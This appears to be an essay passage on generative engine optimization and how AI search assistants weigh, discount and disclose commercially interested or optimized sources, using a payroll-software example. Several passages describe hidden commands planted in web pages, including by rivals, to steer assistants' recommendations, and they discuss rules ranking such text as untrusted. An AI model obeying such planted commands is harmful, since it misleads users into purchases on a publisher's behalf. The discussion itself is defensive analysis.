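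Instructions to the model come closer to discounting optimized sources. Leaked System Prompts' *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), an unofficial copy from the spring, tells Claude to generally believe search results but to be skeptical on some topics, including those "subject to a lot of search engine optimization like product recommendations." Discounting by topic doesn't require detecting which sources were optimized, but it casts the same doubt on an independent laboratory test as on a vendor's list.

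The same copy includes an instruction for Claude to prefer original sources to aggregators, and it lists company blogs as original sources alongside peer-reviewed papers and government sites. That makes sense for questions about what the vendor's software costs. But a model that followed the instruction too literally might also prefer the vendor's list to an independent roundup when asked which software is best.

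The warning about product recommendations is missing from Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 4.7, in *System Prompts* (2026), and from two later ones, *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) from September and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) from November. This is probably because Anthropic publishes only the core of each prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about this. According to its reply, its context also held unpublished blocks, including one on web search and citations. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but the leaked copy fits this account, since its warning is in the search instructions. It is unclear whether current Claude models still receive the warning.

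OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the first version, from 2024, which classed anything a tool returns as untrusted data. The model should treat an instruction on a web page as information and not obey it. The February 2025 version ranks "Untrusted Text" lowest in the chain of command, the order that decides which instructions take priority, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

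This protects users against a page with a hidden command to recommend a product. It doesn't help with the payroll list, which makes a claim without giving the model an order. The model still has to decide how far to believe that claim. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That commitment restrains OpenAI's commercial interest but doesn't cover how the model should handle a publisher's.

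### Labels on the assistants' own ads

eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* (2026) reported that OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 with logged-in US adults on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI labels each ad as sponsored and chooses it partly based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats. OpenAI says on a help page that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot shape or rank its answers, and that an ad is not an endorsement.

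OpenAI may also have considered a less cautious design, with sponsored content placed inside answers. AdGuard's *ChatGPT is rolling out ads* attributes this to a December 2025 report by The Information. AdGuard sells ad-blocking software, so it has its own reasons to stress this. Anthropic sells no ads in Claude products, according to the leaked Opus 4.7 prompt, though developers who build on Claude may show ads in their own products.

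If the payroll vendor bought an ad below an answer that cited its list, only the ad would carry a label, even though the vendor wrote both.

### Readers who never check

The best argument for giving optimized pages less weight is that it protects people who neither open the sources nor notice labels, such as someone who reads an answer on a phone and buys the recommended software a minute later.

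An assistant cites only a few of the pages its search returns, and publishers are studying which ones it tends to cite. Treating every page alike, without correcting for their efforts, is therefore not neutral, because it gives an advantage to the publishers who have studied the assistant best.

Discounting also makes manipulation less profitable. Suppose a GEO firm charges a vendor $1,000 a month and gets it 200 extra citations, each worth $10 in expected sales. The vendor gains $2,000, so it keeps paying. If a discount cuts the extra citations to 80, the vendor gains only $800, which is less than the fee, and has a reason to stop. A discount can therefore deter manipulation without eliminating every extra citation, as long as it brings the vendor's gain below the cost.

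Sellers might even welcome this. If they all pay for the same rewriting method just to keep up with each other, an assistant that made the method useless would save them the fee. Search engines reduced spam by demoting it, but it crept back between updates, so the assistant would probably have to keep up the effort.

### What a penalty on optimization would hit

One argument against penalizing optimized pages is that optimization often adds missing information. AgentGEO, for example, worked largely by supplying what each page lacked. If a university added the prerequisites to a course page, an assistant that penalized optimization would give the page less weight because of the edit that made it useful. The volunteer's mushroom site would lose readers for the same reason.

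Detectors would also make many mistakes on the live web, and even their correct flags wouldn't show that a page is unreliable. Nobody seems to have shown that pages with signs of GEO contain more errors than comparable pages without them. This is the weakest point in the case for a general discount, because an assistant has good reason to trust a page less only if the page is more likely to mislead.

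GEO-Flag wrongly flags AI-written text far more often than human writing, so a plumber who drafts web pages with a chatbot would be much more likely to be wrongly flagged than a company with a staff writer.

Small publishers can also object that a penalty on GEO could protect established companies from new ones. A famous brand can appear in an answer because the model learned about it in training, while an unknown company depends much more on its pages. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because large companies can buy GEO too.

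An assistant should still ignore hidden commands, because they are attempts to control the model, and give invented statistics no weight, because they are false. It can justify both decisions without a general rule about optimization.

### The seller's incentive, in numbers

Another approach is to discount a claim when its publisher profits from it, on the reasoning that a ranking is useful evidence only if different facts would have changed it. If a vendor would rank itself first whatever the facts, its ranking gives the reader no evidence about which product is best.

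Suppose there are ten payroll products, and the owner of the small firm knows nothing about them, so each has a 10% chance of being the best. A source then puts one of them first. Let *a* be the chance that the source would do so if that product were the best, and *b* the chance that it would do so if another product were the best. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

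chance that the product is the best = 0.1*a* ÷ (0.1*a* + 0.9*b*)

For a vendor that always ranks itself first, *a* and *b* are both 1, and the formula gives 10%, the same probability the owner started with. For an independent test that picks the best product 60% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4 ÷ 9, or about 0.044. The formula then gives 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.04), or 60%.

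The numbers are invented, and real sources will fall in between:

| Source that puts the product first | *a* | *b* | Chance that the product is the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor that always ranks itself first | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Vendor that does so half the time when a rival is better | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| Independent test that picks at random | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Independent test that picks the best product 60% of the time | 60% | 4.4% | 60% |

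For its ranking to be as informative as the good test, a vendor would have to refrain from ranking itself first in 93% of the cases where a rival is better. The third row shows that an independent ranking is worth reading only if the tester also knows how to test.

By the same arithmetic, an assistant that doesn't discount a vendor's list can rate the vendor's own product as highly as the one a good test picked. Suppose the test's pick has a 60% chance of being the best, and the vendor's product, which the list puts first, has about 4%. If the assistant mistakes the list for a second test of equal quality, it will give each product a 39% chance.

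Sources that falsely appear independent do even more damage. If two good independent tests both picked the vendor's product, its chance of being the best would be 95%, but if the vendor had planted both reviews, the chance would still be 10%. An assistant that couldn't tell the difference would be 95% confident in either case, which is a good argument for the kind of ban Anthropic adopted.

Optimization doesn't appear in the formula. Adding or removing an FAQ block on a page doesn't change how often a laboratory picks the best product in its tests, or how honest a vendor is in its list.

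The one exception is that GEO can affect which evidence reaches the assistant. Suppose there are five good independent tests, and the vendor hires a GEO firm to promote any test that its product wins, so the assistant finds only that one. The chance that at least one of the five ranks the vendor's product first is 99% if the product is the best and 20% if it isn't. The winning test then gives the product only a 35% chance of being the best, down from 60%, even though the report is honest. The problem still comes from the vendor's interest in what gets promoted. The assistant could correct for it by looking for the other four tests, which a detector that read only the winning report would miss.

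### Discounting the claim and not the page

A vendor's interest in making a sale doesn't weaken every claim on its page. The vendor is probably the best source for its own prices. If its list recommends a rival for firms with more than 500 employees, that advice deserves more trust than usual, because the vendor has little reason to invent it.

Anthropic relies on an interested source even for medicine doses. When a parent asks about an over-the-counter medicine for a child, Anthropic instructs Claude, in the Opus 5 prompt, to find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy, for example on DailyMed, a US government database. The manufacturer profits from each bottle, but its label is still the most reliable place to find the dose, because a false dose would be dangerous, illegal and easy to detect. So the assistant should mainly discount a seller's rankings, praise for its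 own product and criticism of rivals.

Assistants cite so many commercial websites that an assistant that refused to use them would often have little left except its memory, which favors famous names. On a narrow question, such as payroll for seasonal farm workers, vendors may have written the only useful pages. An assistant can partly avoid this problem by using the facts on those pages without treating a vendor's first-place ranking as evidence that its product is best.

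A more serious problem is that the assistant can discount only the interests it finds. Suppose 30% of apparently independent reviews were planted, spread evenly over the ten sellers. A review that appeared independent would then give its top product a 45% chance of being the best. That is less than the 60% for a genuine test, so the planted reviews would make honest ones count for less, but it is far more than the 10% for a signed list. Discounting only open interests would therefore reward companies for hiding theirs.

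### How publishers would adapt

Publishers look for the rules that assistants follow and adjust to them. When an earlier Claude prompt leaked, PPC Land's *Claude AI system prompt leak reveals search mechanisms* analyzed it for marketers and identified topics that trigger a single search as the most direct route to visibility.

A penalty based on visible features would be the easiest for publishers to escape. If assistants discounted pages with FAQ blocks, publishers could delete the blocks and probably lose nothing, since Chen and Koudas found no reliable benefit from them within a website. The Chinese network's move away from ranked lists shows that commercial publishers can change format quickly.

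A detector would work for longer, but a publisher with access to it could rewrite a page until its score fell below the threshold, much as CORE revises pages until an engine ranks them higher. If 70 of 1,000 pages were optimized, a detector that catches 92% of those and wrongly flags 2.6% of the rest would flag 64 optimized pages and 24 others, so 73% of its flags would be right. If three-quarters of the optimizers learned to evade it, it would flag only 16 optimized pages and the same 24 others. Most of the pages given less weight would then belong to publishers who had not optimized them and might not know that the detector existed.

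If an assistant gives less weight to rankings published by a vendor with an interest in the result, the vendor can't fix this by rewording the page and would have to change who publishes the ranking. It could set up a review site that looks independent, which in the United States would risk penalties under the FTC's rule on company-controlled review sites. It could pay for disguised articles elsewhere, which is also risky but harder to detect. Or it could make the web slightly better by concentrating on facts that buyers can check, such as prices and supported tax forms, which an assistant would still use. Which response is most common would depend largely on how often companies that hide their interest get caught, so an assistant that gives less weight to open self-promotion needs to put at least as much effort into finding disguised self-promotion.

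### Could a rival trigger the penalty?

If an assistant penalizes companies for other people's posts, a company's rivals can use the penalty to harm it. Search marketers call the equivalent tactic negative SEO. A payroll company could pay for a burst of crude posts praising a competitor, so that the competitor appeared to have bought them. This would be cheap, judging by the Fudan team's $14 purchase. A rival could also hide an instruction to AI systems in a comment on the competitor's page, or copy the page to many low-quality sites so that it looked like part of a network.

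How easily outsiders can turn a discount on optimized sources against an innocent company depends on the evidence the assistant uses. Outsiders can fake posts, comments and copies, but they can't easily change who owns a website or what its owner sells, so a discount based on ownership is hard to misuse in this way.

The assistant could also ignore suspicious posts without holding them against the product they praise. A rival who bought such posts to get the product penalized would then achieve nothing. But this would also deter companies less, because one that did buy the posts would lose only its $14 and could try again with a different vendor. Google has the same choice between ignoring bought links and punishing them. For assistants, ignoring the posts seems the better default, since the evidence about who paid for them is usually poor. Punishment makes more sense when the company controls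 the page, as with a hidden instruction in its own site's code, but the assistant should first rule out a hacked page or an outsider's comment.

### Does silent discounting need a disclosure of its own?

When an assistant gives a source less weight, neither readers nor publishers can see that judgment. Readers probably don't need a notice each time, because they expect an assistant to prefer good sources. The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering probably wouldn't require one either.

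The case for telling readers is stronger when the company sells ads. If vendors can't get into ChatGPT's answers through GEO, more of them may buy ads below those answers. A policy of discounting commercial pages could thus both protect readers and raise OpenAI's revenue, and outsiders couldn't tell which purpose was behind it. OpenAI's assurance that advertisers can't influence answers doesn't address this, since no advertiser would be involved in the decision. A company that sells ads should at least publish which kinds of sources it discounts and why, and let outsiders test whether it treats advertisers' pages the same as others.

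Publishers have more at stake than readers. The company behind an assistant could notify publishers when it gives their work less weight and hear appeals, as Google does with manual penalties. Appeals would work better for reductions based on ownership than for those based on a detector's score, which a publisher has no good way to contest.

Companies will worry that explaining why some sources get less weight will help people get around the rule. They could publish the principle and keep the mechanics private. Anthropic already does this in another area. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, it tells Claude to explain the principle behind a child-safety refusal but not the cues that triggered it. Secrecy also matters less when a source gets less weight because it has an interest in the claim, since a vendor can't remove that interest by rewriting its content.

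Anthropic's Opus 5 prompt provides a second precedent. Anthropic's safeguards send some questions meant for the more capable Fable models to Opus 5, and a user may not understand why. The prompt gives Claude a passage to use if the user asks. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and gives an average of less than 5% of sessions. A similar statement about sources could give the share of pages the assistant discounts and how often it does so by mistake. The warning about product recommendations has no such statement, and if Anthropic still uses that warning, users know of it only through a leak.

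Whether an assistant can explain why a source got less weight depends on where that happened. If the search system pushes the payroll list down before the model reads anything, the list never reaches the model, and the assistant can't tell the owner why it is missing. If the model reads the list and gives the vendor's ranking no weight, the assistant could include the publisher's name and the reason in its answer.

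## If an assistant discloses, what should it say?

An assistant could warn the owner of the ten-person firm about the payroll list in at least four ways. It could show a general notice about web sources, label the list as probably optimized for AI, state the vendor's interest in the ranking, or offer details on request. The assistant should be able to know that the disclosure is true, and the disclosure should be relevant to the owner's decision and something the owner will read. It shouldn't mislead anyone or defame the publisher, and publishers shouldn't be able to avoid it easily.

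### The payroll answer, four ways

Call the vendor Acme. Without any disclosure, the assistant might answer:

> For a firm with ten employees, Acme Payroll is the best choice. It files federal and state payroll taxes and costs about $100 a month. (source link)

A standing notice would leave this text alone and add a line that appears under every answer:

> Some websites write pages to appear in AI answers.

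A label on flagged citations would change only the link:

> For a firm with ten employees, Acme Payroll is the best choice. It files federal and state payroll taxes and costs about $100 a month. (source link: likely optimized for AI)

A statement of checkable interest would change the answer itself:

> According to Acme, its payroll product files federal and state payroll taxes and costs about $100 a month for ten people. Acme ranks the product first in its own list of ten. This search found no independent comparison.

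With details on request, the original answer would have an "About this source" button that opens a panel:

> - Publisher: Acme, which sells payroll software
> - Product ranked first: Acme Payroll
> - Payment to this assistant for the citation: none
> - Used in this answer for: price, tax filing, ranking
> - Possible signs of optimization: ranked list, FAQ block

### How the four compare

Nobody seems to have tested these notes on readers, so some of the entries below are informed guesses:

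| | Standing notice | "Likely optimized" label | Statement of interest | Details on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the assistant know it is true? | Yes | Often not | Usually | Depends on the detail |
| Does it bear on the decision? | Barely | Weakly | Strongly | Partly |
| Will people read it? | Probably not for long | Some will | Probably more will | Very few |
| Could it mislead or defame? | Unlikely | Yes | Less likely | Depends on the detail |
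| Can publishers avoid it cheaply? | No, but it costs them nothing | Yes, by rewriting | Only by hiding their role | Depends on the detail |

The standing notice is always true because it doesn't name any source, but that also makes it of little use. After a correction for false alarms, the results of Chu and colleagues suggest that about 6–7% of the pages returned by search are optimized. At that rate, an answer with nine citations has a 43–48% chance of including at least one optimized page, if the pages are independent. The owner would see the same notice whether or not the answer included one, even if it cited only the tax authority.

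The "likely optimized" label at least identifies a specific page. Chu and colleagues come closest to supporting it, since they want flags used for transparency and risk analysis, though not for automatic blocking. They also stress that an optimized page isn't necessarily false or harmful, but the label is too short to include that caveat. On the live web, probably a quarter to a third of their detector's flags are also wrong.

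Readers have little chance of noticing those errors. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), people looked at human and AI-generated faces with labels stating their origin. When a label was wrong, responses followed the label more than the face's real source. Faces aren't web pages, but the paper's recommendation to use verifiable records of origin over classification after the fact is sensible for both.

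Liu and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody should label a single page as paid GEO without external evidence. Many readers would probably take "likely optimized" to mean "paid", though it doesn't literally say that. Because optimization is legal, a publisher might struggle to win a defamation case over the label. But the publisher could reasonably ask for proof, and the company behind the assistant could offer only a score.

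A detector could instead look only for the crudest methods. Chu and colleagues trained a version that distinguishes six families of GEO. One family consists of adding commands to favor the page, or filling it with superlatives and claims of authority. When the detector assigned a test text to this family, it was right 98.5% of the time. But the family made up about 8% of the test texts and is presumably rarer on the web, so a larger share of the labels would be wrong there. If a page contains a hidden command, the assistant can quote it instead of giving a probability.

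*GEO Is the New SEO* (Kapelke, 2025) describes a real case where a statement of interest would have helped. Asked for the best SEO agency for cybersecurity companies, ChatGPT called First Page Sage "frequently ranked No. 1 in lists of cybersecurity SEO agencies." Its source was a page on First Page Sage's own website about why the company outranks its competitors. The company has roughly 70 such pages for different industries. It would have been shorter and more accurate for ChatGPT to say that First Page Sage ranks itself first.

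The statement of interest also avoids a contradiction in the first two forms. If the assistant calls Acme the best choice and then adds a warning, the owner has to work out how much of the recommendation to ignore. Here the assistant gives the price without the recommendation.

Calling a source "sponsored" would wrongly imply that Acme had paid the assistant, "biased" is a judgment that Acme could dispute, and "commercial source" would also describe a newspaper. If the assistant instead says who owns the source, it can still be wrong, for instance after one company sells a website to another, but Acme could correct that error with a document.

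An assistant can show information on request if it is useful to only a few people. Wen and colleagues propose a compact "Why this answer" panel and a control that shows alternative evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest telling users when an answer's sources are unusually recent, concentrated on few websites, or mostly from sites where almost anyone can post. They haven't tested this, but an assistant can state such facts without accusing anyone. Competitors, journalists and regulators would probably use the panel, but most readers wouldn't, since Pew found that people rarely click on sources. The panel therefore can't replace a statement in the answer.

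### The case against labeling anything

Nearly every commercial page is optimized to some degree. If 58% of cited pages were optimized, as in ordinary search results, an answer with nine citations would have about five labels. Acme, its rivals and the best independent reviewer might all carry one, so the label wouldn't help the owner choose between them.

Wen and colleagues, who favor disclosure, describe a second objection. With any yes-or-no label, catching more cases means more false alarms, so a broad label will mark many pages wrongly. Disclosure can also lower trust in a source for reasons that have little to do with whether its claims are true. On this view, companies would do better to act against manipulation and improve how they rank sources than to label answers.

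Labeling some pages may also make unlabeled ones look vetted, as Pennycook and colleagues found with headlines. Readers could then be worse off than with no labels if the most deceptive publishers are the best at avoiding labels.

Labels would also appear and disappear as users reworded their questions. Wen and colleagues gave seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions and a paraphrase of each. With the Gemini models, the cited websites changed for every pair. If the owner reworded the payroll question, the assistant could stop citing Acme's list and drop the label, but repeat the same claims from a paid article elsewhere.

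Together these objections make a strong case against labeling optimization. They are weaker against disclosing an interest, which is easier to verify.

### A narrower trigger

Wen and colleagues reply that errors are a reason to avoid broad labels, but not to leave commercial influence undisclosed. They would label an answer only when a source shows a fairly unambiguous sign of a commercial tie, such as an affiliate link, a "sponsored" tag or structured data about funding. The source must also be among those the model used, or support a key claim. Companies would set the threshold to keep false alarms rare, publish the error rates and adjust as marketers change tactics. A brief note would explain that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim wrong.

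This would make labels rarer, but it would probably miss Acme's list, which has no paid links to tag. An honest review site that tags its affiliate links would get a label, while Acme, which ranked itself first, might not. So the trigger also needs to account for who owns the site and what the owner sells.

Ownership alone would be too broad, since assistants cite so many commercial websites. A workable trigger needs two conditions:

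- the publisher gains if the reader follows a claim;
- the answer uses that claim to recommend or compare something.

Acme's ranking meets both conditions. Its price meets the first at most, and a plain attribution ("according to Acme") is enough. A government page on payroll tax meets neither, however carefully someone optimized it.

The assistant would have to keep track of which source supports which claim. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) recommends citations for individual claims, though its reason is to encourage people to read further. It also recommends that AI companies publish quarterly figures, such as how many sources their answers cite and how often people click them. The companies could add how many of their recommendations rely on a source that stands to gain from them.

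A narrower trigger for disclosure does less to keep readers from overtrusting pages without a note. The assistant can at least avoid calling a source "independent" merely because it found no tie. The panel could distinguish "tie found", "no tie found" and "not checked", but few people will open the panel, so some readers will still trust a placed article more than they should.

Elsewhere in the paper, Wen and colleagues want platforms to require explicit attribution whenever optimization is present. That requirement is much broader than their two conditions for labels, and they don't resolve the difference. It would also bring back the question of what counts as optimized.

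### Four harder cases

Suppose a hospital rewrites its accurate page on the warning signs of a stroke so that assistants will quote it. A "likely optimized" label could make readers distrust good advice. This may be rare, since the detector flagged none of 106 Cleveland Clinic pages, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The detector did flag 2 of 61 pages from Medical News Today, a health website. Under the narrower trigger, the stroke page would get no label, because its list of symptoms doesn't recommend anything the hospital sells.

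The same hospital might publish a page that recommends robotic knee surgery, which it performs. The assistant should disclose that interest even if every statement on the page is accurate. It could write, "The hospital, which offers this operation, recommends it for severe arthritis." If a medical guideline makes the same recommendation, the assistant can cite the guideline instead, without a note.

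The narrower trigger fails when an agency has secretly written a forum post. An assistant that retrieves a post like the ones Liu and colleagues bought for $14 gets a username and some praise, but no record of payment.

The assistant can still say, "One anonymous forum user reports switching to Acme." That is true whether the user is a customer or an agency, and it keeps the assistant from presenting one post as "users recommend". Chu and colleagues tested whether language models can sort cited websites by how accountable their publishers are. The best model matched the human labels 85% of the time, and a test with more than 1,600 citations cost about $4. But the two people who did most of the labeling initially agreed only 80% of the time, so people would dispute a grade for accountability. It is easier to establish whether anyone can post on a site. If the company that runs the assistant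 has good evidence that an agency wrote the post, it should exclude the post, because a fake testimonial doesn't help the reader even when it is labeled.

When affiliate links fund an independent review, the reviewer gains if a business owner buys something, but may not care which product. Suppose ten payroll products each cost $1,200 a year. If every vendor pays a 10% commission, the reviewer earns $120 whichever one the owner buys. If Acme pays 30% and the others still pay 10%, the reviewer earns $240 more from an Acme sale and so has a reason to rank Acme first. An assistant can often see that a review contains affiliate links, but it usually can't see the commission rates.

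The note should therefore state the specific interest, such as "This reviewer earns a commission if you buy through its links." A general label such as "commercial interest" would make the reviewer look like Acme, even though a reviewer who tests all ten products may be the best source the owner has. Reviewers would also learn that they lose trust by tagging honestly.

A group that campaigns for a sugar tax publishes a report on sugar and diabetes. It sells nothing, but it gains influence, and perhaps donations, if people believe the report. On a strict reading, the group is an interested source. The commercial signs would not reveal this interest, but the group's website probably would.

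An assistant can accurately and usefully say, "The report comes from a group that campaigns for a sugar tax." But if it identified the campaigners and cited a research institute funded by drinks companies without comment, its notes would favor one side. Describing both the same way is safer than deciding which of them deserves a warning. *The Rise of AI Search* recommends showing disagreement between reputable sources instead of minimizing it, and for a political question that would probably help readers more than a note about either group.

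### A tag from the publisher

Publishers know their own interests better than any assistant does, so they could declare them in a page's code. The most developed proposal, in Wilson's *In Support of Standards for Digital Advertising*, predates the debate about GEO. It calls for a law requiring digital ads and sponsored content to carry a machine-readable mark, such as an "ad" tag around the paid material. Advertisers and creators would tell the platform about a payment, and the platform would add the tag. Browsers could then highlight all ads in the same way, read a warning aloud or hide the ads.

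Wilson designed the tag for browsers and operating systems, but it would suit assistants too. Google's "sponsored" tag marks a link, whereas Wilson's would surround the paid text itself, so an assistant could tell which paragraphs of a newspaper page were advertising. Wilson's tag could also preserve notices that an assistant might otherwise miss. YouTube, for example, has creators tick a box for sponsored videos and then shows a notice when the video plays, but an assistant that reads only a transcript may never receive it.

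Acme's list might still have no tag, since nobody paid Acme to publish it. A law would have to cover self-promotion explicitly, perhaps with a separate tag value for a seller that ranks its own product.

Current work on standards concerns other facts:

- According to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure CG Monthly Meeting*, a community group at the web standards body is discussing how pages could declare how far AI wrote them. Weekly (2026) proposes an HTML attribute for AI disclosure and describes it as a voluntary declaration.
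- A draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, would put similar information in the data that a server sends along with a page.
- IAB Tech Lab (2026), a standards body for digital advertising, has published a draft protocol that lets publishers and AI systems agree on commercial terms for content.

None of these would reveal Acme's interest. If Acme's marketing team had written the list, a tag for human authorship could even make it look more trustworthy.

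Wilson accepts that lazy or malicious advertisers might not label their ads, and expects the standard to be "dead on arrival" without a legal mandate. He argues that the tag would still leave things no worse than they are today. His argument is doubtful once assistants display the tag, because an undeclared paid article could benefit from not having one. Wen and colleagues describe a similar incentive problem, in which companies that hide their motives outperform those that advertise openly.

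A penalty changes this only if companies expect to get caught. A company that cares only about money will hide a tie when:

gain from hiding it > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

US courts can impose a penalty of roughly $50,000 for one knowing violation of the FTC's review rule. If hiding a tie is worth $1,000 to a company, the chance of that penalty has to exceed 2% for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. If hiding it is worth $10,000, the chance has to exceed 20%. The only public enforcement so far has been a round of warning letters, so many companies may reasonably expect a much lower chance than that.

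### A register of agencies

Agencies could instead report their clients and the pages they place to a public register, which an assistant would check before citing a page. If the vendor of the $14 posts had registered them, an assistant could have connected all 13 to one order. But a vendor that disguises its posts has a strong incentive not to register. The register would mostly list agencies that improve their clients' help pages, and readers might come to distrust the wrong firms.

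The closest proposals come from China, and they deal more with oversight than with notices for readers. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* describes seminars at a research academy under the industry ministry, where one proposal was to evaluate the credibility of GEO services. In September 2026 the China Advertising Association of Commerce, a trade association, published five voluntary standards. Securities Times (2026) reports that they set criteria for assessing GEO providers and define common measures of results. They also grade the credibility of sources and ban hidden text, commands to the model and fake endorsements from authorities. For finance and medicine, they require human review of all content.

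These standards would help a client choose an agency, but the measures Securities Times describes don't include a label for readers. The 41 participating organizations included marketing companies and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, which have a stake in how the industry defines acceptable GEO.

Chinese legal scholars put more weight on whether people can recognize a promotion. In *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, Ge (2026) judges GEO by whether it is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate, and would apply existing ad-labeling duties to it. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, likewise ask whether people can tell that a promotion is commercial. They don't regard ordinary GEO as illegal, even when a company repeatedly publishes the same accurate information.

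Chen and Zhu would start with records. Companies and their GEO agencies would log what they produced, where they placed it and when. Content platforms and AI companies would keep records of sources and of how they dealt with illegal content. Unlike a public register, these logs wouldn't identify honest agencies to readers. Investigators could compare the logs after a complaint. An agency could still falsify its own log, but it would be harder to make the false entries match the client's payments and the platform's record of who posted.
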